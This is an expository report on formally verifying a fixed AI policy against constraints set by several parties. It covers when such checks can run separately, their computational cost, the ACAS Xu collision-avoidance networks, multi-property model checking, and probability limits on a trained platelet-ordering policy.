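# When checking a fixed AI policy against many formal constraints splits into separate checks

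## What it means to check a fixed policy against many constraints

Formal verification of an AI policy uses mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search to establish that the policy meets a stated requirement in every situation that a model of its surroundings includes. A policy is the rule that picks an action from what a system observes, and today it is often a trained neural network. Unlike testing, verification also covers situations that nobody thought to try, provided the model includes them.

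The owner of a warehouse robot, its insurer and a workplace regulator might each set a requirement for the robot's policy. In this report, anyone who sets such a requirement is a party, and the requirement in mathematical form is a constraint. The parties may be able to check their constraints one at a time, perhaps in different places and without talking to each other, or someone may have to check all of them together. For a policy that no longer changes, checking one at a time is usually enough. The exceptions include requirements that people often want, such as a cap on total risk or equal treatment of two parties.

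### The parts of a check

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves around an office building with two offices, a conference room, a storage room and a break-room. The robot must keep returning to both offices forever, stay out of the conference room whenever people are using it, and reach the break-room at least once. In the survey, these requirements form a single specification. Suppose instead that they came from four parties: the tenant of each office, the people who hold meetings, and a caterer who needs the robot in the break-room.

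The verifier checks the policy against a world model, which is a mathematical description of the environment. For the robot, the world model lists the squares of the floor plan, the moves available from each square, and the times when a meeting may start or end. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) uses a transition system for this purpose. A transition system consists of states, actions, the transitions each action allows between states, the possible starting states, and labels that record simple facts about each state, such as "the robot is in office 1".

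Fixing the policy removes the robot's choices, but events outside its control, such as when meetings begin and end, can still vary. Each way that events can go produces a different run, meaning one complete sequence of states and actions. Baier and Katoen let runs go on forever. If a system stops, the model can repeat its last state. They call a run's sequence of labels its trace. A constraint that mentions only labels cannot distinguish two runs with the same trace, so we can simply refer to runs.

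A verifier takes the policy, the world model and a constraint, and returns whether the policy satisfies the constraint, ideally with a proof or a run that breaks it. In 2024 Dalrymple and others proposed a family of designs, called guaranteed safe AI, that combines these parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the model. If several parties contribute to the specification, the question arises of whether to check their contributions singly or together.

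### Constraints on runs, on probabilities and on pairs of runs

All four of the robot's constraints are linear-time properties, which are conditions that each run either meets or violates and that the party requires of every run. Baier and Katoen define such a property as the set of label sequences it allows, and a system satisfies the property when all its traces are in that set. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) uses the same definition and addresses the difficulty that an observer of a system in operation sees only the finite beginning of an infinite run. The observer could not tell from any log, however long, that the robot will keep visiting office 1. A verifier working on a model avoids this difficulty because the model determines all the complete runs in advance.

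A threshold property limits the probability that a run meets some condition, or limits an expected value. For example, the people who hold meetings might accept a robot that enters an occupied conference room on at most 1% of working days. No single run, such as one bad day, can break this constraint, so the world model has to supply probabilities. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which an action is chosen in each state and the next state is then drawn at random. When a fixed policy makes all the choices, the result is a purely random process called the induced Markov chain. Some models leave further choices open without assigning them probabilities, such as the hour at which a meeting starts. An environment strategy is one way of settling all those choices, and a cautious party will require its limit to hold under every environment strategy.

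Relational properties, also called hyperproperties, are conditions on two or more runs taken together. For example, a property might require that two runs that start one square apart, with the same meetings, reach the break-room within ten steps of each other. No set of acceptable runs can express this. Suppose two such runs arrive at steps 5 and 50. A system that can produce only one of them passes, whichever one it is, so both runs would have to be in the acceptable set. But a system that can produce both fails. Checking such a property usually means comparing the system with a copy of itself.

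### Why constraints joined by "and" split

Let R be the set of runs that the fixed policy can produce in the world model, and let C₁, …, Cₖ be the sets of runs that k parties accept. The claim is that R ⊆ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ exactly when R ⊆ Cᵢ for every i. The proof takes two lines:

- If R lies inside the intersection, then every run in R belongs to every Cᵢ, so R lies inside each Cᵢ.
- If R lies inside each Cᵢ, then every run in R belongs to all of them at once, so R lies inside the intersection.

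The argument holds for a network of any size, however the constraints relate to each other. The parties don't need to find out beforehand whether their constraints are compatible. If two constraints contradict each other, no run satisfies both, and since the policy produces at least one run, at least one of the two checks will fail.

Baier and Katoen use the example of two traffic lights at a crossing. The first property is that the first light is green infinitely often, and the second is that the two lights are never green together. Lights wired so that one turns red exactly when the other turns green satisfy both properties, and an engineer can verify each one without considering the other. Lights that switch independently satisfy neither. Two lights stuck on red satisfy the second property but not the first, so checking one property doesn't replace checking the other.

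Even a single party's constraint can be split into separate checks. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (2025) restates a classical theorem that every property of infinite runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Informally, a safety property rules out some bad event, and a liveness property is one that any finite beginning of a run could still go on to satisfy. Suppose the caterer requires the robot to stay out of the break-room until it has visited office 1, which is the safety part, and to visit office 1 eventually, which is the liveness part. Two people could check these parts separately, by the same two-line argument.

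The proof above does not cover threshold and relational properties as it stands, because they are not sets of runs, but a more general fact does. Call a statement complete if the policy and the world model determine whether it is true. "Under every environment strategy, the probability of entering an occupied conference room is at most 1%" is complete. So is the condition on the two robots' runs that start one square apart. If k parties each make a complete statement about the same policy in the same model, then by the meaning of "and", all k statements are true together exactly when each is true. A probability limit from one party, a relational property from another and a linear-time property from a third therefore still split into three checks, though the relational check alone may take a lot of computation.

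The general fact does not by itself justify splitting an "and" that sits inside a larger statement. Whether such a constraint splits depends on what comes before the "and". "Every run meets A and B" means the same as "every run meets A, and every run meets B". But "with probability at least 95%, the robot meets A and B" is different from requiring a probability of at least 95% for A and for B separately. Similarly, the existence of a policy that meets A and a policy that meets B does not imply that a single policy meets both, which is why the policy has to be fixed before the parties divide the work.

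Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, apply the same logic to teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for good outcomes. In their formulation, each agent on a cooperative team has its own network, and the team commits a violation if at least one agent can reach an internal memory state from which its network picks an unsafe output. The team therefore complies exactly when every agent complies, so a verifier can check the agents independently and in parallel. The survey leaves open when checks on individual agents are enough to guarantee the safety of the whole team. The doubt seems justified, because two robots may each behave acceptably on their own and still meet in a narrow doorway. A constraint against such meetings concerns the team's combined state, so no check on one robot alone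 can express it.

### Why "or" inside a run does not split

Baier and Katoen also describe a vending machine that takes a coin and then delivers either soda or beer, without letting the customer choose. Let A be the condition that the first drink is soda and B the condition that the first drink is beer. Every run of the machine meets "A or B", but the check "every run meets A" fails because some runs begin with a coin and a beer, and the check "every run meets B" fails because others begin with a coin and a soda.

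Both separate checks can also fail when "A or B" is false. Suppose a fault sometimes makes the machine take the coin and deliver nothing. Both separate checks still fail, and now "A or B" fails too. Two failures therefore don't determine whether "A or B" holds. A single pass would have been enough to show that it does, since a machine that always delivers soda first also always delivers soda or beer first.

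Whether an "or" causes trouble depends on where it appears. "Either every run meets A, or every run meets B" joins two complete statements, so checking each one separately settles it. Those two checks can't always settle "every run meets A or B", because some runs may meet only A and others only B. A party that will accept either of two standards should therefore say whether the policy must meet the same standard on every run or may meet different standards on different runs.

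### What the checks cost

If check i takes time tᵢ, the total work is t₁ + … + tₖ. With one machine for each check, the elapsed time is the largest of the tᵢ. Forty checks of 3 minutes each then take 120 machine-minutes but finish in 3 minutes. With only eight machines, they take five rounds, or 15 minutes. If one of the forty takes 50 minutes and the rest still take 3, the total is 167 machine-minutes, and the wait is 50 minutes even with one machine for each check. Adding machines will not shorten that wait unless the slow check can itself be divided.

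When the checks share no work, the total computation is the sum of what each one needs, but sometimes they can share a lot. An invariant is a condition on single states that must hold in every state the system can reach, such as "the robot is not in an occupied conference room". Baier and Katoen check an invariant by a search that starts from the initial states, follows every transition and tests the condition at each new state. The same search can test forty conditions in each state, so the machine explores the states only once. When a test fails, the search still has the path to that state in memory, so the party whose constraint failed can receive the start of a run that violates it. The first failure shows that the policy doesn't satisfy all the constraints, but most parties will still want the remaining results, if only to know how much needs repair.

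The standard language for richer linear-time properties is linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* explains how to check a formula of this logic using Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states and reads a run label by label. It accepts an infinite run if it can pass through one of its accepting states infinitely often while reading the run.

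To check a constraint, the verifier negates it and translates the negation into an automaton that accepts exactly the violating runs. It then combines this automaton with the system, so that the two move in step, and searches for a run that the system can produce and the automaton accepts. If there is none, the constraint holds. For a system of size N and a formula of length n, Vardi gives a time bound of N · 2^O(n), which is proportional to the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. He notes that researchers consider such a bound reasonable because specifications are usually rather short.

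That justification weakens when forty parties each add a formula. If someone joins the forty formulas with "and" and passes the result to a general translator, the bound on the number of states is exponential in the total length. If each formula has length 10 and the constant hidden in the O is 1, forty separate automata have at most 40 × 2¹⁰ = 40,960 states in total, whereas the bound for the combined formula, ignoring the connecting "ands", is 2⁴⁰⁰, roughly 10¹²⁰.

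A single combined check can avoid this exponential penalty. A run violates "φ₁ and … and φ₄₀" exactly when it violates at least one of the φᵢ, so the automaton for the combined violation is the forty small automata side by side, with a free choice at the start of which one to enter. This is Vardi's construction for the union of two automata, in which the numbers of states add. One search with the combined automaton therefore has about the same worst-case bound on computation as forty searches with the small ones. The exponential figure is also only an upper bound. A good translator may exploit the structure of the long formula, and the automata for formulas that engineers commonly write tend to stay fairly small. Separate checking therefore protects against the worst case but isn't guaranteed to reduce computation.

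Growth in the number of automaton states becomes hard to avoid when constraints are joined by "or" within each run. A run violates "A or B" only if it violates both, so the verifier needs an automaton that tracks two violations at once. Vardi's construction for intersection keeps a pair of states, one from each automaton, and a pointer to the automaton that must reach an accepting state next. Two automata with n₁ and n₂ states give one with 2 · n₁ · n₂ states.

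*Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* gives an example of a formula that requires two chains of events, "eventually p₁, then p₂, then p₃" and the same for q₁, q₂ and q₃, where events in a chain may coincide. An automaton needs four states to follow one chain, three for waiting and one for having finished, but at least 16 to follow both. If the constraint is that every run leaves at least one chain unfinished, the verifier has to search with the 16-state automaton. Two separate automata, one for each chain, would have only 8 states in total, but they would also detect runs that complete only one chain, which the constraint permits.

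### Verdicts, values and joint distributions

So far the parties have needed only a yes-or-no verdict from each check. For a threshold property, the verdict depends on a value, such as the probability being compared with the threshold. Checking some constraints requires these values, while checking others requires more information.

Suppose the people who hold meetings allow the robot to enter an occupied conference room on at most 5% of days, and the caterer allows it to miss the break-room on at most 5% of days. Two verdicts, one for each limit, settle whether the robot satisfies both. Now suppose the building's owner allows at most 5% of days to have any failure. Two positive verdicts don't settle whether the robot meets this limit, but the probabilities of the two failures sometimes do. If each is 2%, the chance of at least one failure is at most their sum, 4%, so the robot meets the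 limit. If each is 4%, the chance of at least one failure lies anywhere between 4%, when the two failures always fall on the same days, and 8%, when they never do. To decide this case, the owner needs the joint distribution of the outcomes, that is, the probability of both failures, only the first, only the second, and neither.

Verdicts, values and joint distributions require different degrees of cooperation. A party sharing a verdict announces only whether the policy passes, and can keep its constraint and calculations private. Sharing a value means disclosing a number. Finding the joint distribution usually requires someone to put both constraints into one calculation on one model, so the checks are no longer separate. This is necessary less often than it may seem. For example, checking a limit on the sum of two expected costs requires only the two values, since expectations add even when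 the costs are correlated.

A verifier may fail to reach a verdict. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that do not compute a network's possible outputs exactly but enclose them in a larger set that is easier to handle. If the larger set contains nothing unsafe, the policy passes. If it contains an unsafe output, the network may actually be able to produce that output, or the enclosure may be too loose. The usual remedy is to split the region of inputs into smaller pieces and try again, which in the worst case takes exponentially many attempts. When each check can return "yes", "no" or "unknown", the combined answer is "yes" if every check returns "yes" and "no" if any check returns "no". Otherwise it is "unknown", but the parties know which constraints need more computing time.

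### What a result means outside the model

Each of these results holds only for the world model used. According to Marzari and colleagues, most methods for verifying learned policies assume that the environment's dynamics are known or closely approximated, while real systems are subject to disturbances, drift and modelling errors. Checks of a single decision avoid part of this assumption. They verify that the network picks no forbidden action for any input in a given region, without modelling the environment. But they cannot account for the consequences of a sequence of decisions, and someone still has to choose the region.

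Splitting the work does not reduce this dependence. If a door that opens onto the corridor is missing from the model, it is missing from all forty checks on that model, so forty positive verdicts are no better evidence about the door than one.

Each party can check a linear-time constraint on its own simplified model, as long as that model includes every run of the real system and perhaps some extra ones. This works because, as Baier and Katoen prove, if every trace of one system is also a trace of another, then every linear-time property of the second holds for the first. For example, the caterer's model could leave out meetings and allow the conference room to be busy or free at any moment. If the robot reaches the break-room on every run of that model, it also does so on every run of the real system. A simplified model may be much smaller, which is another advantage of checking separately,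 but the check may also reject a good policy because of runs that never happen in the real system. For threshold properties, the simplified model must also give a safe bound on the probabilities of the runs.

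## Collision-avoidance networks checked one rule at a time

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises whether to turn, in which direction and how sharply. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a burden for certified aircraft hardware. They later trained 45 small neural networks that can replace the table and need less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked a prototype of these networks against ten rules, one rule and one network at a time. A single team wrote up all ten rules, but the checks would have run the same way if a regulator, a manufacturer and an airport had each contributed some.

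### The networks, the rules and the run times

The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two determine which network is used. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time values, making 45 in total. The selected network takes the other five quantities as input and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The advisory with the lowest score is the best. Each network has 300 hidden nodes in six layers.

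The policy consists of all 45 networks and the step that selects among them, so each rule can be checked one network at a time, as well as separately from the other rules. Some rules apply to nearly all the networks and others to just one.

| Rule | Situation and requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: clear of conflict scores at most 1500 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 time out | 109.6 |
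| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 holds, 35 fail | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: clear of conflict is not the best | 42 | all hold | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: clear of conflict is not the best | 42 | all hold | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right is the best | 1 | holds | 5.4 |
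| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict is the best | 1 | holds | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: neither strong turn is ever the best | 1 | times out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left is the best | 1 | fails | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left is the best | 1 | holds | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, in a different network from rule 6: clear of conflict is the best | 1 | holds | 5.5 |

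The hours exclude the five checks that timed out. The other 166 took about 244 hours in total, or an hour and a half each on average, but the times varied widely. Rule 4 took about five minutes per network, while rule 6 took 50 hours on a single network. Running every check on a separate machine would still have taken at least 50 hours.

Tools are now expected to finish these checks much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which all thirteen tools attempted the ACAS Xu rules, among other problems. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 checks, which matches running the first four rules on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The time limits for all 186 add up to six hours, or just under two minutes per check on average, so a tool that took Reluplex's 50 hours on one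 check would score nothing for it. The comparison with 2017 is rough, because these are limits rather than measured run times and most of the tools used graphics processors.

α,β-CROWN came first across the competition's 3,618 checks, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. ACAS Xu is now one of the smaller problems, with about 13,000 parameters in each network, compared with 138 million in the contest's largest network.

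### How one query works

Rule 3 covers an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, when both are flying fast. These limits define a box in the five-dimensional input space. The forbidden output region is the set of score lists in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The solver searches the box for an input whose scores fall in this region. The rule fails if the solver finds such an input, called a counterexample, and holds if the solver proves that none exists.

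Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification, since it concerns a single evaluation of the network. All ten rules have this form, unlike global robustness, which compares two copies of a network. Because the rules check only single decisions, a network could satisfy all ten and still guide an aircraft into a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that identified regions where the lookup table's advice prevents collisions.

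The search is difficult because of the hidden nodes. Each is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Once the solver fixes one of these two cases for every node, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, can solve them. But 300 nodes allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network.

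Reluplex extends the simplex method by letting the values assigned to a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function. The paper illustrates this with a small network that takes a number x, computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x) in two hidden nodes, and adds them. The goal is to find an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. The solver starts with every value at 0. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
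2. The output is the sum of the two hidden nodes, so the solver raises the result of the first node to 0.5 as well.
3. That node now breaks its ReLU, because it turns an incoming 0 into 0.5. The solver raises the incoming value to 0.5.
4. The incoming value must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second node receives −0.5 and correctly returns 0.

Every condition now holds, and x = 0.5 answers the query. The solver never had to split a ReLU, which means considering its two cases separately. On the ACAS Xu networks, it split a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Often, after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, it could deduce which case applied to each of the others.

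### Splitting a rule into comparisons

Rule 5 requires strong right to have the lowest score at every input in the rule's box. Strong right must therefore score no higher than each of the other four advisories, such as clear of conflict and weak left, so the rule splits into four checks. Each check searches for an input at which one of these advisories scores lower than strong right. The rule holds if all four searches find nothing. If a search finds such an input, the rule fails, and the result also shows which advisory scored lower.

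Rule 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, so at every input at least one other advisory must score lower. That advisory can differ from input to input. For example, a network might give "strong right" the lowest score when the intruder is slightly to the left, and "strong left" the lowest score when it is slightly to the right. The rule therefore has to be checked as a whole, like the "soda or beer" condition on the vending machine.

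The "or" rule is easy to check whole in this case. A violation is an input at which clear of conflict scores no higher than any of its four rivals, so the solver needs one search with four inequalities, while the "and" rule takes four searches. Each alternative in the "or" rule adds only an inequality, whereas joining linear-time properties with "or" multiplies their automaton states.

Some of the other rules mix the two patterns:

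- Rule 6 accepts intruders on the left or on the right but not straight ahead, so its input region consists of two boxes. The rule must hold in both boxes and against all four rivals, which gives eight searches.
- Rule 7 says that strong left is never the best advisory and that strong right is never the best. It splits into two searches, each with four inequalities.
- Rule 8 allows either clear of conflict or weak left to be the best, and the choice may vary from input to input. It does not split into one check for each permitted advisory. It does split by forbidden advisory: the rule fails exactly when weak right, strong left or strong right scores lower than both permitted ones. That gives three searches with two inequalities each.

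The competition's file format also allows a check to be split into parts. According to Ladner and colleagues, a specification describes the counterexamples to a rule, rather than the rule itself, as an "or" of several "ands". A solver can search each "and" separately, and the rule holds if none of the searches finds a counterexample. But solvers don't have to search separately, and Agate, an early-stage entrant in 2026, merges all the subproblems into one model.

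### Combining failures and timeouts

Of the 171 checks that Katz and colleagues ran, 130 showed that the rule held for the network, 36 found a counterexample and 5 timed out. The policy therefore does not satisfy all ten rules. Any one of the counterexamples is enough to show this, so the timeouts don't affect the conclusion.

On rule 1, 41 networks pass and 4 are unknown, so we don't yet know whether the whole policy follows the rule. The 41 positive results are still useful to a party that cares only about this rule. They guarantee that the policy follows it whenever the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation select one of those networks, so the party can concentrate its computing time on the other four.

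The failures also call for different responses. Rule 2 failed because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable. Rule 8 failed because its network's output differed from the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. If whoever set rule 2 withdraws it, and retraining fixes rule 8 without breaking anything else, the combined verdict changes from "no" to "unknown", because four checks of rule 1 and one of rule 7 timed out.

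Retraining a network also invalidates its earlier results. Rules 1 to 4 apply to the network that failed rule 8, so changing it means repeating five checks. The other 166 results still hold if the other 44 networks are unchanged. A single combined result for the whole policy would not show which results still hold.

A counterexample is easier for another party to confirm than a verdict that a rule holds. It is an input, so anyone with the network can run it and look at the scores. When tools disagree, the competition requires a tool that reports a violation to produce an input that demonstrates it. The reliability of a verdict that a rule holds depends on the solver. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, and although its developers kept the rounding errors small, they do not claim that its results are fully sound. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, sometimes reports that a rule holds after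 sampling and optimisation, which may miss a violation. Its developer calls such results high-confidence but unsound.

The chance that at least one verdict is wrong can grow with the number of checks. If each of forty positive verdicts has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the combined chance can be as high as 4%. Parties that plan to combine their verdicts should therefore agree on which solvers to accept.

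### Whether separate checks save computation

Separate checks can repeat a lot of work. In *On-the-Fly Decomposition of Specifications in Software Model Checking* (2016), Apel, Beyer and colleagues measured how much work was repeated in checking Linux kernel modules, which are components of the operating system such as device drivers. They used 14 rules about the correct use of kernel functions, for example that a process must not acquire the same lock twice and that a driver must release every USB device it has reserved.

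They first took a random sample of 250 modules for which at least two rules were relevant. Checking each rule separately, with 15 minutes allowed per check, gave 3,394 of a possible 3,500 verdicts and took 53 hours of processor time. They then checked all 14 rules together, allowing the same total time of three and a half hours per module. The joint check was faster for 199 of the 250 modules, and the average speed-up was 5.2.

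But the total time rose to 97 hours, and the joint approach lost 5.6% of the verdicts. The average speed-up does not reflect the increase in total time because it counts every module equally. A module that goes from ten minutes to two has a speed-up of 5 but saves only eight minutes. One that never finishes uses three and a half hours. Fourteen modules ran out of time without a result, and they account for 49 of the 97 hours.

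For one of the drivers, checking certain rules together sharply increased the analysis time. Checking five rules separately took 174 seconds of analysis, including 110 for the rule on releasing USB devices. The other four took 64 seconds separately and 63 together. But checking the USB rule together with two of those four took 3,200 seconds, compared with 153 for the same three separately, and a check of all five together did not finish in an hour and a half. Checking some rules together still saved time, because each check also has to read the program and prepare it for analysis. With this included, five separate checks took 339 seconds, while checking the USB rule alone and the other four together took 250.

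A mixed approach did better than either extreme. The verifier started with all 14 rules, monitored its progress, and set aside rules that caused trouble to check separately later. On the 250 modules, this took 33 hours and lost 16 verdicts. On the full set of 4,336 modules, Apel and colleagues report that it cut the total time from 400 hours to 130, with an average speed-up of 8.0 and 112 lost verdicts. That average somewhat overstates the benefit, because more than half of the modules had no relevant rules, and a joint check can dismiss all 14 at once. Calculated the same way, the average speed-up for the sample of 250 was 5.5.

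Kernel modules are ordinary programs, so these figures don't carry over directly to neural networks, but checks of the ACAS Xu rules could also share work. Rules 1 and 2 have the same input box, so any limits on the hidden nodes that a solver derives from the box alone are valid for both. The four comparisons inside rule 5 also share a box, so they can reuse limits in the same way. Rules 3 and 5 have different boxes and would have less to share.

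### Proofs that assume the other constraints

Checks can also share work by relying on each other's constraints. *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)* (Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues, 2017) does this for computer hardware with a method called "just-assume". For each property, the verifier tests whether that property can fail at the last step of a run in which all the properties hold at every earlier step. It never proves these assumptions separately.

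This reasoning is valid for safety properties, although it looks circular, because a violation of a safety property happens at a definite step. If a run violates any of the properties, there is a first step at which one fails. All of them held until then, so the assumptions were true, and the check of the property that fails at that step will find the violation. So if no check finds a violation, no run violates any of the properties.

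The argument works only if there is a first failure. Suppose two robots each wait for the other to move. One party requires that robot 1 eventually move, and another requires that robot 2 eventually move. Each requirement follows if the verifier assumes the other, yet both robots may stand still forever. The method also does not help with the ACAS Xu rules, which concern a single decision and so have no earlier steps to make assumptions about.

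The drawback is that a positive result may be conditional. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of a counter that should return to zero when it reaches a limit but, because of a bug, does so only if a request signal is on at that moment. One property says that the signal is always on, and the other that the counter never exceeds its limit. Both are false. With just-assume, the first fails but the second passes, because the counter works as long as the signal stays on. An engineer learns to start with the signal, but someone who needs to know whether the counter can exceed its limit learns only that this property can't be the first to fail. If every property passes, all the results are unconditional.

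In exchange, the method can save a lot of time. Without the assumptions, an established tool took 1,278 seconds on an 18-bit version of the counter and found no answer within an hour on a 20-bit version. Just-assume took 0.02 seconds on each. On a competition design with 33 properties, separate checks without assumptions left 23 unsolved after seven hours. With assumptions, the verifier finished in 22 seconds and found that two of the properties could be the first to fail.

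On eight designs whose properties were all true, checking the properties jointly did slightly better overall than just-assume. Joint checking took 335 seconds on one design, where just-assume took 746, but 3.4 hours on another, where just-assume took 35 minutes. Joint checking becomes less reliable with very many properties. When Goldberg and colleagues tried the first 100 properties of a design with 13,784, the joint check settled none of them in ten hours, while just-assume settled 97 in under an hour.

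Part of the saving comes from also reusing facts across proofs. To prove a property, the verifier finds additional facts about the states that the design can reach. These facts hold regardless of which property led to them, so the verifier can use them in later proofs about the same design. On a design with 630 properties, just-assume without this reuse left 505 unsolved after ten hours. With reuse, it solved all 630 in 1.9 hours. On a design with only five properties, however, reuse made the verifier much slower.

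So parties can have independent verdicts even when their checks share much of the work. The method determines what they must disclose. Just-assume requires all the constraints to be available to every check. Reusing facts about the design requires sharing only those facts, so a party can contribute them without publishing its constraint, although others may be able to infer something about the constraint from them.

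## Probability limits on a trained blood-bank ordering policy

The ACAS Xu rules concern single decisions and involve no probabilities, but a blood bank's risk of running out of stock depends on months of decisions and on chance. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a neural network to order blood platelets and computed the probabilities of running out of stock and of filling the store completely. Suppose a hospital sets a limit on the first probability and the blood bank's finance office sets a limit on the second. The parties and limits are hypothetical, but the probabilities are Gross's.

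### The ordering problem and the training

Platelets keep for only about five days, so a blood bank that orders too many has to throw some away, but ordering too few may leave patients without. The world model is a Markov decision process based on a regional blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands, where hospitals need about 144 pools of platelets a week. The model counts platelets in units of four pools to keep its size down, and the store holds at most 30 units.

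Each state records the day of the week, how many units have each number of days left before they expire, from one to five, and the size of any order on its way. The policy orders between 0 and 30 units on weekdays, as long as they fit in the store, and nothing at weekends. Random demand then arrives, averaging from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. The blood bank issues its oldest units first and discards any that expire, and the day's order arrives in time for the next morning. Ordering and demand are separate steps in the model, so 200 steps cover 100 days.

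Gross trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, over 25,000 simulated episodes of up to 200 steps each. The network has three hidden layers of 256 nodes. The reward function penalized each unit of unmet demand five times as heavily as each expired unit. The best average score during training was −47.13, but neither party could work out its own risk from that score because it combines the two penalties.

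### How the tool builds the chain

COOL-MC is also the name of the tool, which Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, introduced to connect trained policies to Storm, a program that computes probabilities in Markov models. For the platelet policy it works as follows:

1. The tool starts in the model's initial state.
2. It gives the state to the network and records the order that the network picks.
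3. It looks up which states can follow that order, and with what probabilities, and adds these transitions to the chain. It ignores every other order that the policy could have placed.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each new state until no new ones appear.
5. It passes the finished chain and the property to Storm.

COOL-MC needs only the network's output in each state, so the number of layers and nodes hardly matters, whereas Reluplex had to analyze each ReLU. But COOL-MC has to visit the reachable states one by one. It therefore requires states and actions that a computer can list, and a policy whose choices depend only on the current state.

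The full platelet model has 1,684,220 states and about 20.4 million transitions. The chain for running out of stock has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions, and the chain for a full store has 5,115 states and 40,770 transitions. Each has about 0.3% of the model's states. The two chains differ slightly in size because the tool leaves out states that are irrelevant to the property being checked. For example, what happens after the first stockout doesn't affect whether one occurs.

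The checked policy must also choose actions the same way as the policy in use. PPO can train a network that assigns a probability to each action, and developers can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared the two methods on a game in which a climber has to avoid falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 when the policy always took the most likely action and 1 when it sampled. The results agreed on two other games.

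A random policy still gives a Markov chain. The probability of moving from one state to another is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that the policy picks the action times the probability that the action leads to the new state. But the chain tends to be larger. In the climbing game, it had 40,960 states instead of 8,192, and the check took 1,313 seconds instead of 146.

### From the chain to a probability

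A small invented example shows how to compute the probability of eventually reaching a state. A patient in a mild condition recovers with probability 0.6 and becomes severely ill with probability 0.4. A severely ill patient returns to the mild condition or dies, each with probability 0.5. Let m and s be the probabilities of eventual recovery from the mild and severe conditions. Then

m = 0.6 + 0.4s and s = 0.5m.

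Substituting the second equation into the first gives m = 0.6 + 0.2m, so m = 0.75 and s = 0.375.

*A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives the general rule for the probability of reaching a target state. This probability is 1 in a target state and 0 in any state from which no path leads to the target. In every other state, it is the average of the probabilities in the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. Once the zeros are filled in, these equations have exactly one solution. Without that step, the equation for the state in which the patient has died would be d = d, because that state never changes, and any number would satisfy it. The number of equations grows in proportion to the number of states, as *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) points out, so a smaller chain reduces the work.

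The blood bank's chain has no final state. If a stockout remains possible from every state of a finite chain, one will eventually happen with probability 1, so a useful limit must cover a fixed period. For a fixed number of steps, the verifier can calculate the probability of a stockout within zero steps, then one, and so on, instead of solving equations. Suppose stock is normal, low or empty. From normal, it stays normal with probability 0.9 and becomes low with probability 0.1. From low, it returns to normal with probability 0.8, stays low with probability 0.1 and runs out with probability 0.1.

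| Steps remaining | Probability of running out, from normal | Probability of running out, from low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.119 |

Each row uses only the row above it. For example, the last entry is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.1 = 0.119. For the platelet policy, the same method takes 200 rounds over 41,987 transitions, or about 8.4 million multiplications, which a modern computer finishes quickly.

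### Two limits and two verdicts

Within 200 steps, the trained policy runs out of stock with probability 0.029 and fills the store with probability 0.0105. If the hospital allows at most a 0.03 probability of running out and the finance office allows at most a 0.02 probability of filling the store, the policy meets both limits.

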